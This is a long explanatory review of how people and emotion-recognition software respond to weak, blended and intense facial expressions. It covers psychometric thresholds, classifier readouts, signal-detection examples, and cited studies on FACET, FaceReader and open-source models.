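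A classifier's curve is smooth only when the experimenter pools faces. Suppose the classifier switches to "fear" at 22% for one actor and at 31%, 38% and 57% for three others. With images every 10%, it is right about none of the four actors at 20%, one at 30%, three at 40% and 50%, and all four at 60%. With 100 actors, the curve would look much like a human psychometric function, but its slope would measure differences between faces, because the curve is steeper when the switching levels are closer together. The slope of one person's curve for one face instead reflects variation within that person. *A robust method for measuring an individual’s sensitivity to facial expressions* collected enough answers from six participants (40 per level for each of six faces) to fit such curves.

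Some researchers make a classifier variable on purpose. RichardWebster and colleagues switched off a random half of the units in two layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and ran the same tests with five random draws. The runs mostly followed the same course, but at some levels their accuracy differed by up to 16.5 percentage points. The classifier has no noise in normal operation, so these differences show how much the result depends on particular units.

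The guess rate and lapse rate also mean something different for a classifier. If "neutral" is among its labels, the curve for fear starts at the share of neutral faces that it calls fearful rather than at one in six, and the experimenter has to measure that share on the 0% images. A person's lapses come from momentary failures such as blinks, but a classifier that recognises only 70% of the full-strength fearful faces misreads the other 30% every time. The limit of 0.06 on λ makes sense for an attentive person but would force a bad fit here. Such a classifier also has no 75% threshold on that set of faces, so the correct result is "not reached" rather than a number from an extrapolated curve.

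For a classifier, testing every image on the continuum is usually better than using an adaptive method, because running each image takes little compute. Repeated halving can find a single clean switch between 0% and 100% to within 1% in seven images. But some continua may have several switches, with the answer going from "neutral" to "fear", back to "neutral" and then to "fear" again, and halving would find only one of them.

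### The readout can move the threshold

A classifier's threshold depends on both the classifier and its readout. A hypothetical program has two labels, anger and neutral. Its anger-minus-neutral logit, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of anger to the probability of neutral, is 10*x* − 4, where *x* is the intensity as a proportion. If the readout picks the label with the higher score, the program outputs "anger" when 10*x* − 4 is above zero, so its threshold is 40% intensity.

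Now suppose that the program reports anger only when its probability is at least 0.8. The odds must then be four to one, so the logit must reach ln 4, or 1.386:

$10x - 4 = 1.386, \quad x = 0.539$

The stricter readout therefore moves the threshold from 40% to 54%.

The second figure also depends on how widely the program spreads its scores. If an engineer halves all the logits, as some methods for making a program's confidence more realistic would do, the formula becomes 5*x* − 2. Anger is still the higher-scoring label from 40% onwards, but its probability doesn't reach 0.8 until 68%. Two programs that give every face the same label can therefore have very different thresholds under a probability cut-off.

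Removing an answer option also has a large effect. Suppose the original program has a third label, sadness, whose logit relative to neutral is −3 at every intensity. Anger's logit, 10*x* − 4, exceeds −3 once intensity passes 10%. If the experimenter ignores the neutral score, as in a human task with no "neutral" key, the threshold falls from 40% to 10%.

The two-picture task is the strangest case. A natural way to run it on a classifier is to choose the picture with the higher anger-minus-neutral logit. The neutral face has a logit of −4 and a 1% morph has −3.9, so this program would be right at every intensity above zero. A person couldn't use such a tiny difference because trial-to-trial variation would swamp it. The program has no such variation, so any difference in the right direction counts as a correct answer, even one caused by morphing artefacts.

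The choice of readout should follow from the question. Someone who wants to know when an installed program will report anger needs the cut-off in use. For a comparison with people who name expressions, the highest score among the same options is the closest match. Either way, the experimenter should fix the readout before seeing the results, since trying several and reporting the lowest threshold would flatter the program. (Models that answer in text add another step, from words to a label.)

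### PsyPhy

RichardWebster and colleagues tried their PsyPhy framework on five object-recognition networks that other researchers had introduced between 2012 and 2014. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

The first step is to find each network's "preferred view" of every class of object, which is the image that gets the network's highest score for the correct label. The software searches the available photographs of a class, or tries many rotations and sizes if the object is computer-generated. If the network fails after this image is altered, the failure should be due to the alteration.

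The software then alters each preferred view by increasing amounts. For each kind of alteration to photographs, such as blur or a change of contrast, it made 200 altered images per class, spaced most finely near the original. With about 1,000 classes, each network classified roughly 201,000 images per alteration. The share of classes that the network gets right at a given level of alteration is one point on the item-response curve.

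RichardWebster and colleagues used two tasks. In the labelling task, the network chose among 1,000 labels. In the matching task, which needed no labels, the software compared the network's internal description of an altered image with its descriptions of the original and of an object from another class. The answer was correct if the original was the closer match. Even with only these two options, accuracy fell to about 60% or lower when objects shrank to a fifth of their size, though their structure was still clearly visible. The PsyPhy group applied the approach to face recognition in 2018, and *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (Nicholson, 2020) adapted it to programs that recognise the same pedestrian in different camera images.

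For expression intensity, the equivalent of a preferred view is the full-strength face that a classifier recognises most confidently. Starting from this face and weakening it step by step isolates the effect of intensity well, but it excludes every actor whose full expression the classifier misreads, so the result is a best case. An operator who wants to know how often the classifier will fail on the public needs a random sample of faces. Each network also has its own preferred views, so two networks may have been tested on different images.

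PsyPhy smooths the item-response curve instead of fitting a psychometric function to it. It replaces each point with the average of 15 neighbouring levels, repeating the end values to fill the window at the edges. Smoothing assumes no particular shape, so a dip in the middle of the curve can remain visible, whereas a Weibull fit would remove it. However, smoothing gives no separate guess rate, lapse rate or slope, and it blurs sharp changes. If accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% on a continuum with 1% steps, the smoothed curve crosses 75% about three percentage points after the jump. A typical morph continuum with 10% steps has only 11 images, fewer than the 15 points in the window, so it is safer to plot the raw proportions and join them with straight lines.

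### Comparing a classifier with people

RichardWebster and colleagues also tested up to 24 people per task, and found that people and networks behaved consistently in only two of 11 experiments. People were better in most cases. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the conditions differed. In the labelling task, people chose among three options and the networks among 1,000, so guessing would be right 33% of the time for people and 0.1% for networks. People saw each image for only 50 milliseconds, which made their task harder by an unknown amount. They also judged just one level of each alteration, which is too few to locate a threshold.

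Taking the network's highest score among the same three labels would have been an easy way to equalise the number of options. The same approach works for expressions. If people have six emotion keys and no neutral key, the experimenter can ignore the classifier's neutral score, but it is better to give people a neutral key if the classifier uses that label in practice. Refusals should also be treated the same way for people and classifiers. Stacchi and colleagues let participants answer "I don't know" and had the computer pick an expression at random when they did. In such a comparison, a classifier that finds no face should also get a random pick, or the experimenter should count both kinds of refusal as errors.

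Many classifiers crop a face and shrink it to a fixed number of pixels before they analyse it. If the aim is to compare how well people and classifiers use the same information, people should see that version too. How large the face appears also matters. In *A robust method for measuring an individual's sensitivity to facial expressions*, some participants lost part of their advantage for happy over fearful faces when they were moved further away, which made the faces appear smaller.

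Exposure time has no direct equivalent in a classifier, which processes the whole image however long that takes. Researchers should therefore choose an exposure time that fits their purpose and report it. Brief exposures test the first moments of human vision. If the question is whether a program should replace a person who studies a photograph, people should have as long as they want to look at each face.

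The person and the classifier also need the same criterion and guess rate, or the scoring alone may shift a threshold by several points, as it did for the invented observer.

The last requirement is a confidence interval that reflects the number of faces. Suppose that a classifier's switching levels for 20 actors average 40%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error is 12/√20, or 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 46%. If the experimenter shows every image 40 times and counts 800 separate observations, the interval shrinks to between 39% and 41%, but this precision is false because the repeats add no new information. For a threshold taken from a pooled curve, the experimenter can estimate the interval by drawing actors at random with replacement, recalculating the threshold, and repeating this a few thousand times. Each draw should include an actor's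 whole continuum, because neighbouring morphs of one face are nearly identical.

Experiments on people need this precaution too. Marneweck and colleagues used only two actors for each emotion, so their averages may depend heavily on how those two people smiled or frowned. An interval for the difference between people and a classifier should account for which participants and which actors were chosen.

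## Where people stop recognising weak and mixed expressions

People can detect a smile at about 8% of its full strength if they can compare it with a neutral picture of the same person. They need a stronger expression to name an emotion, and many people cannot reliably name fear even at full strength.

### Detecting an expression and naming it

In *A happy story*, Gao and Maurer (2010) measured how well 24 adults and 72 children aged about five, seven and ten detected six emotions. They morphed photographs of actors from neutral to full expression in 20 steps of 5%, of which the five-year-olds saw only ten. Participants sorted the pictures into toy houses, as in the later experiment by Gao and colleagues. The houses were for happiness, surprise, fear and neutral in one round, and for sadness, disgust, anger and neutral in the other. The threshold was again the intensity at which participants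 put half of the faces into any house except the neutral one.

Marneweck and colleagues' two-picture task also measures detection. They gave it to 15 young adults, showing each picture for a fifth of a second. *A robust method for measuring an individual’s sensitivity to facial expressions* reports thresholds from the same task for 11 people.

In a 2016 experiment, *Recognition Thresholds for Static and Dynamic Emotional Faces*, Calvo, Avero and colleagues asked 96 students to name the emotions on the faces of 24 actors. The faces were shown at seven intensities from 20% to 100%, for one second each. The students chose among six emotions, with no neutral option. The recognition threshold was the lowest intensity at which they did better than chance, on a measure that counts false alarms as well as correct answers.

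| Emotion | Gao and Maurer (adults): detection, one face, 50% "not neutral" | Marneweck and colleagues: detection, two pictures, 75% correct | *A robust method for measuring an individual’s sensitivity to facial expressions*: detection, two pictures, 75% correct | Calvo and colleagues: naming, six options, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 20.8% | 7.8% | 8% | 20% |
| Surprise | 20.2% | not tested | not tested | 40% |
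| Anger | 20.9% | 10.5% | not tested | 40% |
| Disgust | 23.9% | 13.6% | not tested | 40% |
| Sadness | 31.1% | 16.9% | not tested | 40% |
| Fear | 20.7% | not tested | 14% | 50% |

Detection thresholds are roughly twice as high in the sorting task as in the two-picture task, probably in large part because the two-picture task includes a neutral picture. A participant who has just seen someone's neutral face can pick out the expressive picture from a slight change at the mouth, but one who sees only a single photograph has to judge whether the person's mouth always looks that way. Caution also raises thresholds in the sorting task, because a participant who suspects a faint smile can still put the picture in the neutral house. The two tasks also use different criteria.

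Sadness was the hardest emotion to detect in both tasks. Fear was as easy to detect as happiness in the sorting task but clearly harder with two pictures. Thresholds can also differ between studies that use the same method. The young women whom Gao and colleagues tested with toy houses had thresholds of 11% to 20%, compared with 21% to 31% for Gao and Maurer's adults on the same four emotions. Sex is unlikely to be the main reason, because female participants in the earlier experiment had thresholds only about three points lower than male participants. The difference may instead come from endpoint photographs that showed expressions of unequal strength.

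The naming thresholds are higher for every emotion except happiness, even though "above chance" is a lenient criterion. Calvo and colleagues tested nothing below 20%, so the true figure for happiness may be lower. Rodger, Lao and Caldara (2018) required 75% correct in *Quantifying facial expression signal and intensity use during development*. They asked 159 people, from five-year-olds to adults, to name six emotions, and used QUEST to choose among morphs 1% apart. Happiness again had the lowest threshold. For fear, most participants did not reach 75% even at full intensity, so they had no threshold, although Gao and Maurer's adults could tell a fearful face from a neutral one at about 21%.

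Confusions between particular emotions account for much of this gap. In Gao and Maurer's study, adults misnamed 27% of the disgusted faces that they had judged to be expressive, almost always calling them sad. They misnamed 18% of the surprised faces, mostly as fearful, but fewer than 1% of the happy ones. Greater intensity helped, but even at full intensity they sorted only 70% of disgusted faces and 77% of surprised faces correctly. The available answers also mattered, as adults misnamed 11% of fearful faces when they could choose surprise, compared with 5% in an earlier experiment by Gao and Maurer when they could not.

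### Faces in motion

Movement makes weak expressions easier to name. Half of the students in Calvo and colleagues' experiment saw videos that started with a neutral face and reached the target intensity after 0.9 seconds. At 20% intensity, these students named 49% of the expressions correctly, compared with 42% for students who saw still pictures. At 30% intensity, the figures were 59% and 49%. But the thresholds were the same for both groups, perhaps because the tested intensities were 10 points apart, too far to reveal a small shift.

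Those videos were morphs, but Wingenbach and colleagues tested recordings of real movement. Their ADFES-BIV set contains clips that end at low, intermediate or high intensity. In their main study, 92 people chose among nine emotions and neutral, and were right 69% of the time. Accuracy rose with each step up in intensity. Viewers rated even the low clips at 42% intensity on average, so most of these expressions were probably strong enough to notice, and the errors more likely came from misnaming them.

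Stacchi and colleagues tested the same people on still and moving faces. Their thresholds are the percentage of image structure that had to be intact for people to be correct 44% of the time, not the intensity of the expression. The table shows the median threshold for young adults, with the range of the middle half of participants in brackets.

| Expression | Still face | Moving face |
|---|---|---|
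| Happiness | 13% (11–15%) | 7% (6–9%) |
| Sadness | 18% (14–30%) | 15% (11–28%) |
| Surprise | 24% (18–35%) | 12% (8–27%) |
| Disgust | 24% (19–33%) | 18% (14–25%) |
| Anger | 26% (17–46%) | 15% (10–39%) |
| Fear | 30% (16–63%) | 30% (13–69%) |

Movement lowered the threshold for every expression except fear. The moving faces started from neutral, while the still ones showed the full expression for the whole second, so the advantage did not come from seeing it for longer.

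Rodger and colleagues measured thresholds for image structure and expression intensity in the same people and found that the two tasks produced different patterns of answers, especially in children. Making a smile fainter changes the expression itself, which adding noise to the picture does not do.

### The response to rising intensity

Gray and colleagues measured observers' responses to expressions in three ways. They found that the response accelerates as a weak expression intensifies and levels off as the expression becomes strong.

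Gray and colleagues first recorded brain activity from the scalps of 24 adults who watched a minute-long stream of different faces, five per second. Every fifth face had an expression and the rest were neutral, so brain activity that repeated once a second, or at multiples of that rate, was a response to the expressions. They could not distinguish this response from background noise at expression intensities up to 12%, but it was clear from 48% upwards. The response grew roughly in proportion to intensity to the power 1.42 (95% interval 1.32 to 1.55), so doubling the intensity multiplied the response by about 2.7.

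In a detection test, the same adults watched two short streams and chose the one with an expressive face. They reached 81.6% correct at 31% intensity. That threshold is far higher than those in the two-picture task, but the expressive face appeared for only a fifth of a second among strangers' faces, and the criterion was stricter. The psychometric function was also steep, with a Weibull shape of 2.3, whereas a response proportional to intensity would give about 1.3.

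The third experiment measured how much stronger one expression had to be than another before people could tell which was which. Six people completed thousands of trials each. When the weaker face was neutral, they needed a difference of about 29 percentage points. When it was already at 15% intensity, they needed only about 18 points, and at 60% or 75% they needed more than 29. Gray and colleagues explain this dip with a formula for the internal response *R* to intensity *I*:

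$R = \frac{I^p}{Z^q + I^q}$

The constants *p*, *q* and *Z* come from fitting the data. At low intensities $I^q$ is tiny compared with $Z^q$, so the response grows as $I^p$. At high intensities $Z^q$ hardly matters, and the response grows much more slowly, as $I^{p-q}$. If *p* were 2 and *q* were 1.5, doubling a very weak expression would quadruple the response, but doubling a very strong one would raise it by only 41%. If people notice a difference whenever two responses are a fixed distance apart, they can detect the smallest changes in intensity where the curve is steepest.

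A possible alternative explanation for the dip is that a face at 15% intensity helps simply by hinting at which emotion to look for. Gray and colleagues tested this by telling five participants the emotion in advance, and the dip remained.

The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for flattening. Marneweck and colleagues asked people to pick the stronger of two expressions, once with intensities between 10% and 50% and once with intensities between 50% and 90%. The difference people needed was almost the same in both ranges (6.3 and 6.1 points for happiness, 12.7 and 11.4 for sadness), whereas the formula predicts a clear increase. Gray and colleagues object that this experiment mixed several starting intensities in each condition. However, the weaker face was at 10% to 25% in the low range and at 50% to 65% in the high range, so mixing alone should not hide a large difference.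 In favour of flattening, the fitted curve closely matches ratings of expression strength that other researchers published in 1997, which also flatten at high intensities. The shape of the curve above about 50% therefore remains uncertain.

### Blends of two emotions

People may see a morph halfway between happiness and sadness as a mixture or as just one of the two emotions. If they perceive expressions categorically, they should find it easier to tell two faces apart when the faces lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the emotions than when they lie the same distance apart on one side.

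Researchers test for categorical perception of expressions with two tasks. In the identification task, people name the expression in each morph, which shows where the boundary lies. In the ABX task, they see faces A, B and X one after another and decide whether X is the same as A or B. Etcoff and Magee reported evidence of categorical perception in 1992 using computer-generated line drawings. In *Categorical perception of morphed facial expressions* (1996), Calder, Young and colleagues repeated and extended the work with photographic-quality morphs. They found that each continuum split into two sections, and that people were better at telling apart pairs of faces that straddled the boundary.

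Calder and colleagues could also predict the ABX results from the names people had given. A simple model illustrates the logic. Suppose an observer remembers only a label for each face, and guesses if A and B have the same label. If the observer calls A happy with probability $p_A$ and B happy with probability $p_B$, the chance of a correct answer is

$\frac{1}{2}[1 + (p_A - p_B)^2]$

This is barely above 50% for two faces that the observer calls happy 95% and 90% of the time, but 68% for two faces on either side of the boundary, called happy 80% and 20% of the time.

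Schiano, Ehrlich and Sheridan came to the opposite conclusion in their 2004 conference paper, *Categorical Imperative NOT*. They filmed two drama students moving from one expression to another over eight seconds, and took nine frames from each film. They also made morphs between the end frames. They asked 40 students to rate how much of each of six emotions, and of neutral, was in every picture, rather than making them choose between two emotions. In more than 60% of the transitions, participants reported more than one emotion in at least three of the nine pictures.

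In a second experiment, 20 students saw two morphs side by side and said whether they were the same or different. Accuracy rose gently along the anger-to-fear continuum and was roughly flat along the others, without a peak at the boundary. Response times showed no sign of a boundary either.

The answer format probably explains much of the disagreement about naming. Someone who sees 60% anger and 40% sadness must answer "anger" if those are the only two options, which makes gradual perception look abrupt. Schiano and colleagues found the most categorical pattern when they analysed morphs and counted only mixtures of the two endpoint emotions, which was the closest match to earlier experiments. A sharp switch in forced answers is therefore weak evidence that people see no mixture.

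The disagreement about telling faces apart is harder to settle. Schiano and colleagues blame the memory load of the ABX task, since people may remember the word "happy" better than the face. That is plausible, but Calder and colleagues had already tested a memory explanation and found no support for it, a result the 2004 paper does not discuss. Its evidence against a peak is also thin, because it comes from morphs of one actor and the researchers judged the curves by eye. With the reported 20 trials per plotted point, the standard error at 75% accuracy would be about 10 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a modest peak.

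Gray and colleagues suggest that a category boundary may be an extreme form of the nonlinear response described above. If the response changes fastest in the middle of a continuum, equal steps are easier to tell apart there, even though perception is continuous. This account could reconcile the advantage that Calder and colleagues found with the mixtures that people reported in 2004, though it would not explain flat accuracy. Most likely, people are somewhat better at telling faces apart across a boundary in some tasks, but still see gradations on either side of it.

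### How far individuals differ

Thresholds vary from person to person, even for one emotion and one task. In the two-picture task of Marneweck and colleagues, the standard deviation of the threshold was 1.9 points for happiness and 5.0 for sadness. If thresholds follow a normal curve, about two-thirds of people would start to detect happiness between 6% and 10% intensity, and sadness between 12% and 22%.

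People's thresholds can vary much more for naming an expression. The middle half of the young adults tested by Stacchi and colleagues needed between 11% and 15% of the image structure to name a happy still face, but between 16% and 63% to name a fearful one, so an average threshold for fear describes few of them well. The 21 older adults (average age 69) needed a median of 90% for fearful still faces, and some never reached the 44% criterion. The older group varied so much that the average threshold of a woman who cannot recognise familiar faces after a brain injury did not differ reliably from theirs.

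Children generally need stronger expressions than adults do, but the difference is smaller for happiness. Gao and Maurer's five-year-olds needed 43% intensity to detect sadness but only 26% for happiness, a threshold not reliably different from that of adults. In Rodger and colleagues' naming task, thresholds for anger, disgust, sadness and surprise fell by roughly 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points with each year of age.

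Individuals also differ in which faces they find easy. *A robust method for measuring an individual’s sensitivity to facial expressions* reports that 10 of its 11 participants were reliably more sensitive to happiness than to fear, and the other showed no reliable difference. When results were separated by actor, some participants detected fear more easily than happiness in certain of the six actors, and the pattern varied between participants. A set with few actors can therefore make one person look unusually insensitive and another look normal.

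Some of the measured variation is error. Gao and Maurer showed each adult only 40 pictures per emotion, one of each actor at each intensity, so a few careless answers could move a threshold. Three people in *A robust method for measuring an individual’s sensitivity to facial expressions*, who each completed at least 280 trials per expression, showed no reliable change between two sessions. Three people are too few to show how stable thresholds are in general, but the result suggests that the variation is not all error.

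A comparison with a machine should therefore show where the machine falls in the human range as well as how far it is from the average. Suppose a classifier in Gao and Maurer's sorting task had a detection threshold of 35% for sadness. Its threshold would be about four points higher than the average adult's. But the adults' standard deviation was 6.5 points, so if their thresholds were normally distributed, the classifier would still be more sensitive than about 27% of them. The true share would be somewhat smaller, because measurement error makes the adults' thresholds look more spread out than they are.

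## Expression classifiers on faces of rising intensity

In the 2018 KDEF-dyn validation, the scores from FACET, a commercial program that scores a face separately for each emotion, first rose at about 13% of full intensity for smiles and about 37% for sadness. The program probably gives the right answer only at much higher intensities. Other studies have compared software with people on subtle, neutral and extremely intense faces, but their results disagree, partly because they used different kinds of faces and counted answers in different ways.

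### How FACET's scores rise

Calvo and colleagues made the KDEF-dyn set from photographs of 20 women and 20 men in the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF), a standard collection of posed expressions. They morphed each person's neutral face into six full expressions, and ran version 6.1 of the classifier FACET on all 31 images in each sequence. An increase of 1 in FACET's score for an emotion means that its estimated odds are ten times higher.

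For each emotion, the researchers looked for the lowest intensity at which the average score for the 40 faces was significantly higher than at 0%. They call this the threshold, but "onset" is a safer name because it isn't defined by correct answers crossing a criterion.

| Expression | Onset (intensity) | Average score at full intensity | Variation in scores explained by intensity | People correct on the full clips |
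|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 13.3% | 6.4 | 85% | 98.5% |
| Disgust | 20.0% | 4.2 | 78% | 77.8% |
| Surprise | 23.3% | 3.5 | 73% | 93.7% |
| Anger | 26.7% | 1.7 | 52% | 91.7% |
| Fear | 26.7% | 1.6 | 57% | 68.6% |
| Sadness | 36.7% | 1.7 | 53% | 80.7% |

Calvo and colleagues report that some scores rose more steeply than others, but plotted the curves without fitting slopes. The two middle columns roughly show the differences. A full smile reached odds of about 2.5 million to one, compared with 40 to one for full fear. Intensity explained most of the variation in the happiness scores. For anger, fear and sadness, nearly half of the variation came from differences between the actors.

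Steepness also affects the onset, because a steep curve rises above the scatter between actors at a lower intensity than a shallow one. Happiness could therefore have the lowest onset even if all six scores began to rise at the same intensity.

FACET's scores for individual facial movements suggest why the smile stands out. The program scores 20 action units, which are visible movements of particular facial muscles. In full smiles, raised lip corners averaged 4.1, whereas no movement in the fearful or sad faces averaged more than 1.6. A lowered brow is also ambiguous, because it scored between 1.5 and 1.9 in sad, angry and disgusted faces.

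An onset can be far from a failure threshold, as an invented example shows. Suppose FACET's fear score averages −3 on neutral faces and rises in a straight line to the measured 1.6. At the onset of 26.7% intensity, the score would be about −1.8, a probability of less than 2%. The score would not reach 0, which is even odds, until 65% intensity, so a user with a cut-off of 0 would see no fear reported on a typical face until well past the "threshold".

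The onset depends on the statistics as well as on FACET. With 400 actors instead of 40, smaller rises would become significant and every onset would probably fall, even though FACET had not changed. The analysis also treated the 1,240 scores for each emotion as if they came from 1,240 different faces. Comparing each morph with the same actor's neutral face would have removed the fixed differences between actors and probably revealed earlier rises. The scores therefore probably begin to rise at intensities below the published onsets, while FACET probably begins to identify the emotion correctly only at intensities above them.

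Morphing artefacts are unlikely to explain the order of the emotions. Calvo and colleagues measured brightness, contrast and noise in every image. All three changed with intensity, but none differed significantly between the six expressions. Artefacts could still have contributed to the rise within each continuum, and the researchers did not run FACET on blends of two neutral photographs to check.

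Calvo and colleagues published the scores for every face at every intensity step. Readers can use these scores to find a true failure threshold, the intensity by which FACET has switched from neutral to the correct label for 75% of the 40 actors.

The comparison with human observers covers only full expressions. Within each emotion, the actors whose expressions people recognised most often tended to get the highest probabilities from FACET. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.65 for fear, 0.76 for disgust and 0.89 to 0.95 for the other four emotions. People also answered faster when FACET's score was higher.

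FACET and people agreed less on the ranking of the emotions. Disgust had FACET's second-highest score and second-lowest onset, but people recognised it less often than any expression except fear, and called 13% of the disgusted faces angry. People identified anger correctly 92% of the time, but FACET gave it a low score. FACET's onset for fear was the same as for anger, although people need a stronger expression to name fear than to name any of the other five emotions. The human thresholds use a different criterion from FACET's onsets, so only the order of the emotions can be compared.

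### Weak expressions and unusual ones

A weak face in KDEF-dyn is a less intense version of a standard expression. Everyday expressions can also be unusual in form, such as disgust without a wrinkled nose. Yitzhak, Giladi and colleagues made video clips of subtle expressions for *Gently does it* (2017) without restricting the performers to the standard facial movements. People found these expressions harder to recognise than standard ones, but still recognised them well and rated them as more natural. A software classifier that did very well on the standard expressions did very badly on the subtle ones.

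In *Training machine learning algorithms for automatic facial coding*, Büdenbender, Höfling and colleagues (2023) list the classifier's accuracies as 88% and 21%; random guessing among six emotions gives 17%. They identify the classifier as the Computer Expression Recognition Toolbox (CERT), whose algorithm is also the basis of FACET.

The subtle clips used by Yitzhak and colleagues differed from the standard ones in form as well as strength, so the 67-point drop cannot be attributed to weakness alone. Expert coders of facial movement found that the subtle clips lacked many of the key movements in the standard ones. *Judgments of Subtle Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2014) had already made this distinction in research on human observers, using both low-intensity versions of standard expressions and variants of them.

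Low intensity alone is enough to cause a large drop in accuracy. In *The impact of different facial expression intensities*, de Araujo, Nunes and Machado-Lima (2022) ran five pre-trained, open-source models on 1,512 frames from ADFES-BIV, a set of filmed expressions by Wingenbach and colleagues. The three intensity levels come from the same recorded movement, so the form of the expression stays roughly the same. The models correctly classified 60% to 74% of the peak frames from high-intensity clips, but only 17% to 29% of the low-intensity frames.

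The threshold below which a model fails can be roughly estimated as the intensity at which it scores halfway between guessing and perfect, which is 57% correct with seven labels. All five models scored above 57% on the high-intensity peaks and far below it on the low-intensity frames. Their thresholds therefore lie somewhere between the low level, which viewers of the original clips rated at 42% intensity, and the high level, which they rated at 66%. None of the models reached 75% correct even at the high level.

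The low-intensity figure may understate performance, however. The total works out to six frames per clip (12 actors, seven expressions and three levels), so some frames may come from the start of a clip, when the face was still almost neutral.

Classifiers are also less accurate on expressions that take an unusual form. Büdenbender and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on measurements of facial movement in photographs of 69 women from standard collections. Accuracy was about 83% to 87% on women from the same collections who were not in the training data, but only 53% to 70% on 69 female students with no training in posing expressions. The students tried to pose the emotions fully, so the test was not designed to study weak expressions, although amateurs may well produce fainter expressions than trained actors.

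A cleaner experiment would exaggerate the subtle clips by morphing until people rated them as intense as the standard ones. Any accuracy the classifier regained would show how much of its failure was due to low intensity, and most of the remaining gap would come from the form of the expressions. For now, the 21% figure is good evidence that an old classifier failed on natural-looking expressions, but we can't infer much from it about how intense a standard expression had to be for that classifier to recognize it.

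### Why success on neutral faces can raise the threshold

*Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral* (Lewinski, 2015) tested FaceReader, a commercial program from Noldus, on 100 photographs of actors posing with no expression. Seventy came from KDEF and 30 from a similar collection made in Warsaw. FaceReader classified the faces as neutral 90% of the time, compared with 59% for people, according to the ratings published with the collections.

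The human percentage is the share of people who chose "neutral", whereas FaceReader's is its average score for neutral (from 0 to 1), which Lewinski used as a stand-in for accuracy. A face with a neutral score of 0.6 would count as 60%, even if "neutral" was its highest-scoring label and therefore FaceReader's answer. The share of faces that FaceReader labelled correctly could therefore be above 90%. Some of the human errors may also have been vague answers such as "indistinct" or "anticipation", which the collections offered alongside the basic emotions.

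FaceReader scored higher on both KDEF and the Warsaw pictures. Noldus had trained it on KDEF but not on the Warsaw pictures, so familiarity with the photographs does not explain the gap.

A bias towards "neutral" is a more serious possibility. The test contained no emotional faces, so a program that answered "neutral" to everything would have scored perfectly. Even a mild bias could produce the reported gap without any difference in sensitivity.

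In signal detection terms, suppose that each increase of 20 percentage points in expression intensity raises the average evidence for emotion by one standard deviation. Two observers are equally sensitive, but one reports an emotion when the evidence is more than 0.23 standard deviations above the neutral average, and the other only when it is more than 1.28 above.

| | Neutral faces called neutral | Faces at 20% intensity called expressive | Intensity at which 75% are called expressive |
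|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient observer | 59% | 78% | 18% |
| Strict observer | 90% | 39% | 39% |

On neutral faces, the strict observer matches FaceReader's figure and the lenient observer matches the human figure. But the strict observer's detection threshold is 21 percentage points higher than the lenient one's, and it misses most expressions at 20% intensity. It would therefore rank first in a test that used only neutral faces and last in one that used only faint expressions.

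Lewinski cites earlier tests in which FaceReader was right on 88% to 89% of expressions, so it didn't answer "neutral" to everything. It could still have the milder bias, because the strict observer in the example would also detect nearly every full-strength face. The three classifiers that Büdenbender and colleagues trained on standard photographs show how the problem can arise, since all three mistook students' expressions for neutral more often than those of trained actors. These classifiers used FaceReader's measurements of movement but not its rule for naming emotions, so they provide only indirect evidence about FaceReader.

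A simple test of the explanation would be to run FaceReader on each actor's neutral face and on morphs of the same actor at 10% to 40%, and to report the false alarms together with the detections. If FaceReader were more sensitive than people, it would detect more of the weak expressions than they would at the same false alarm rate.

### Agreement across 14 collections

People and software were about equally accurate in a much broader comparison. In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020) used 162 clips from nine collections of posed expressions and five of spontaneous ones. The 124 human participants were right 65.1% of the time and the FACET software 65.4%. They also made similar mistakes. People mistook fear for surprise 28% of the time, compared with 19% for FACET, and both sometimes mistook anger for disgust.

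The scoring favored FACET somewhat on weak expressions. Participants divided 100 points of confidence among six emotions, "other emotion" and "neutral", but FACET's answer was always one of the six emotions. Participants could therefore mistake a faintly sad face for a neutral one, while FACET could not. Leaving out a neutral option can lower a program's threshold considerably, so the equal averages do not show that FACET would have detected the same faint expressions in normal use, with neutral among its labels.

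Studies also differ in how they combine scores across video frames. Krumhuber and colleagues converted FACET's score for each frame into odds, added up the odds over the clip, and chose the emotion with the largest total. They note that Yitzhak and colleagues had averaged the raw scores instead. The two methods can give different answers for the same clip.

In an invented clip of 100 frames, disgust always scores 0, while anger scores −1 in 95 frames and 3 in the five frames at the peak of the expression. Averaging the scores gives −0.8 for anger and 0 for disgust, so the result is "disgust". Summing the odds gives about 5,010 for anger (95 × 0.1 plus 5 × 1,000) and 100 for disgust, so the result is "anger" with 98% confidence. When the odds are summed, a short, strong expression can determine the result, whereas averaging dilutes it with the nearly neutral frames around it. The choice between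 these two readouts could explain part of the contrast between the poor result on subtle clips in 2017 and the equal scores in 2020.

Krumhuber and colleagues then ran FACET alone on 3,812 clips, which included nearly all the basic expressions in the 14 collections. It was right on 70% of the posed clips and 45% of the spontaneous ones. Its accuracy ranged from 97% on two posed collections to 26% on a spontaneous one.

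Intensity probably contributes to this gap. In the smaller sample, people rated the posed clips at 4.5 out of 7 for intensity and the spontaneous ones at 3.7, and they recognised the more intense clips more often. But the spontaneous clips also had smaller faces and more head movement, so intensity may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers also calculated how closely each face matched the standard pattern of movements for its emotion. This score explained 26% of the variation in whether FACET was right. However, the score is a sum of FACET's own confidence in the relevant movements, so a strong smile would score higher than a faint smile of the same form. FACET also supplied both the score and the answers the score was meant to explain. The result supports the idea that standard-looking faces are easier for FACET, but it doesn't separate the effect of an expression's form from the effect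 of its weakness.

### Extremely intense faces

Stronger expressions are not always easier to read. *A Peek at Peak Emotion Recognition* (Michelson, Aviezer and Peleg, 2022) used 176 photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost a point. In earlier research, people who saw only the faces could barely tell winners from losers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When only the bodies were visible, it was 0.93.

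The researchers ran four networks, which other groups had trained to name expressions, on the faces and compared each network's scores for happy and sad. The areas under the curve were 0.55, 0.57, 0.60 and 0.70. With 88 pictures of each kind, the standard error is about 0.04, so the two lowest results are hard to distinguish from guessing, but the best network clearly did better than people.

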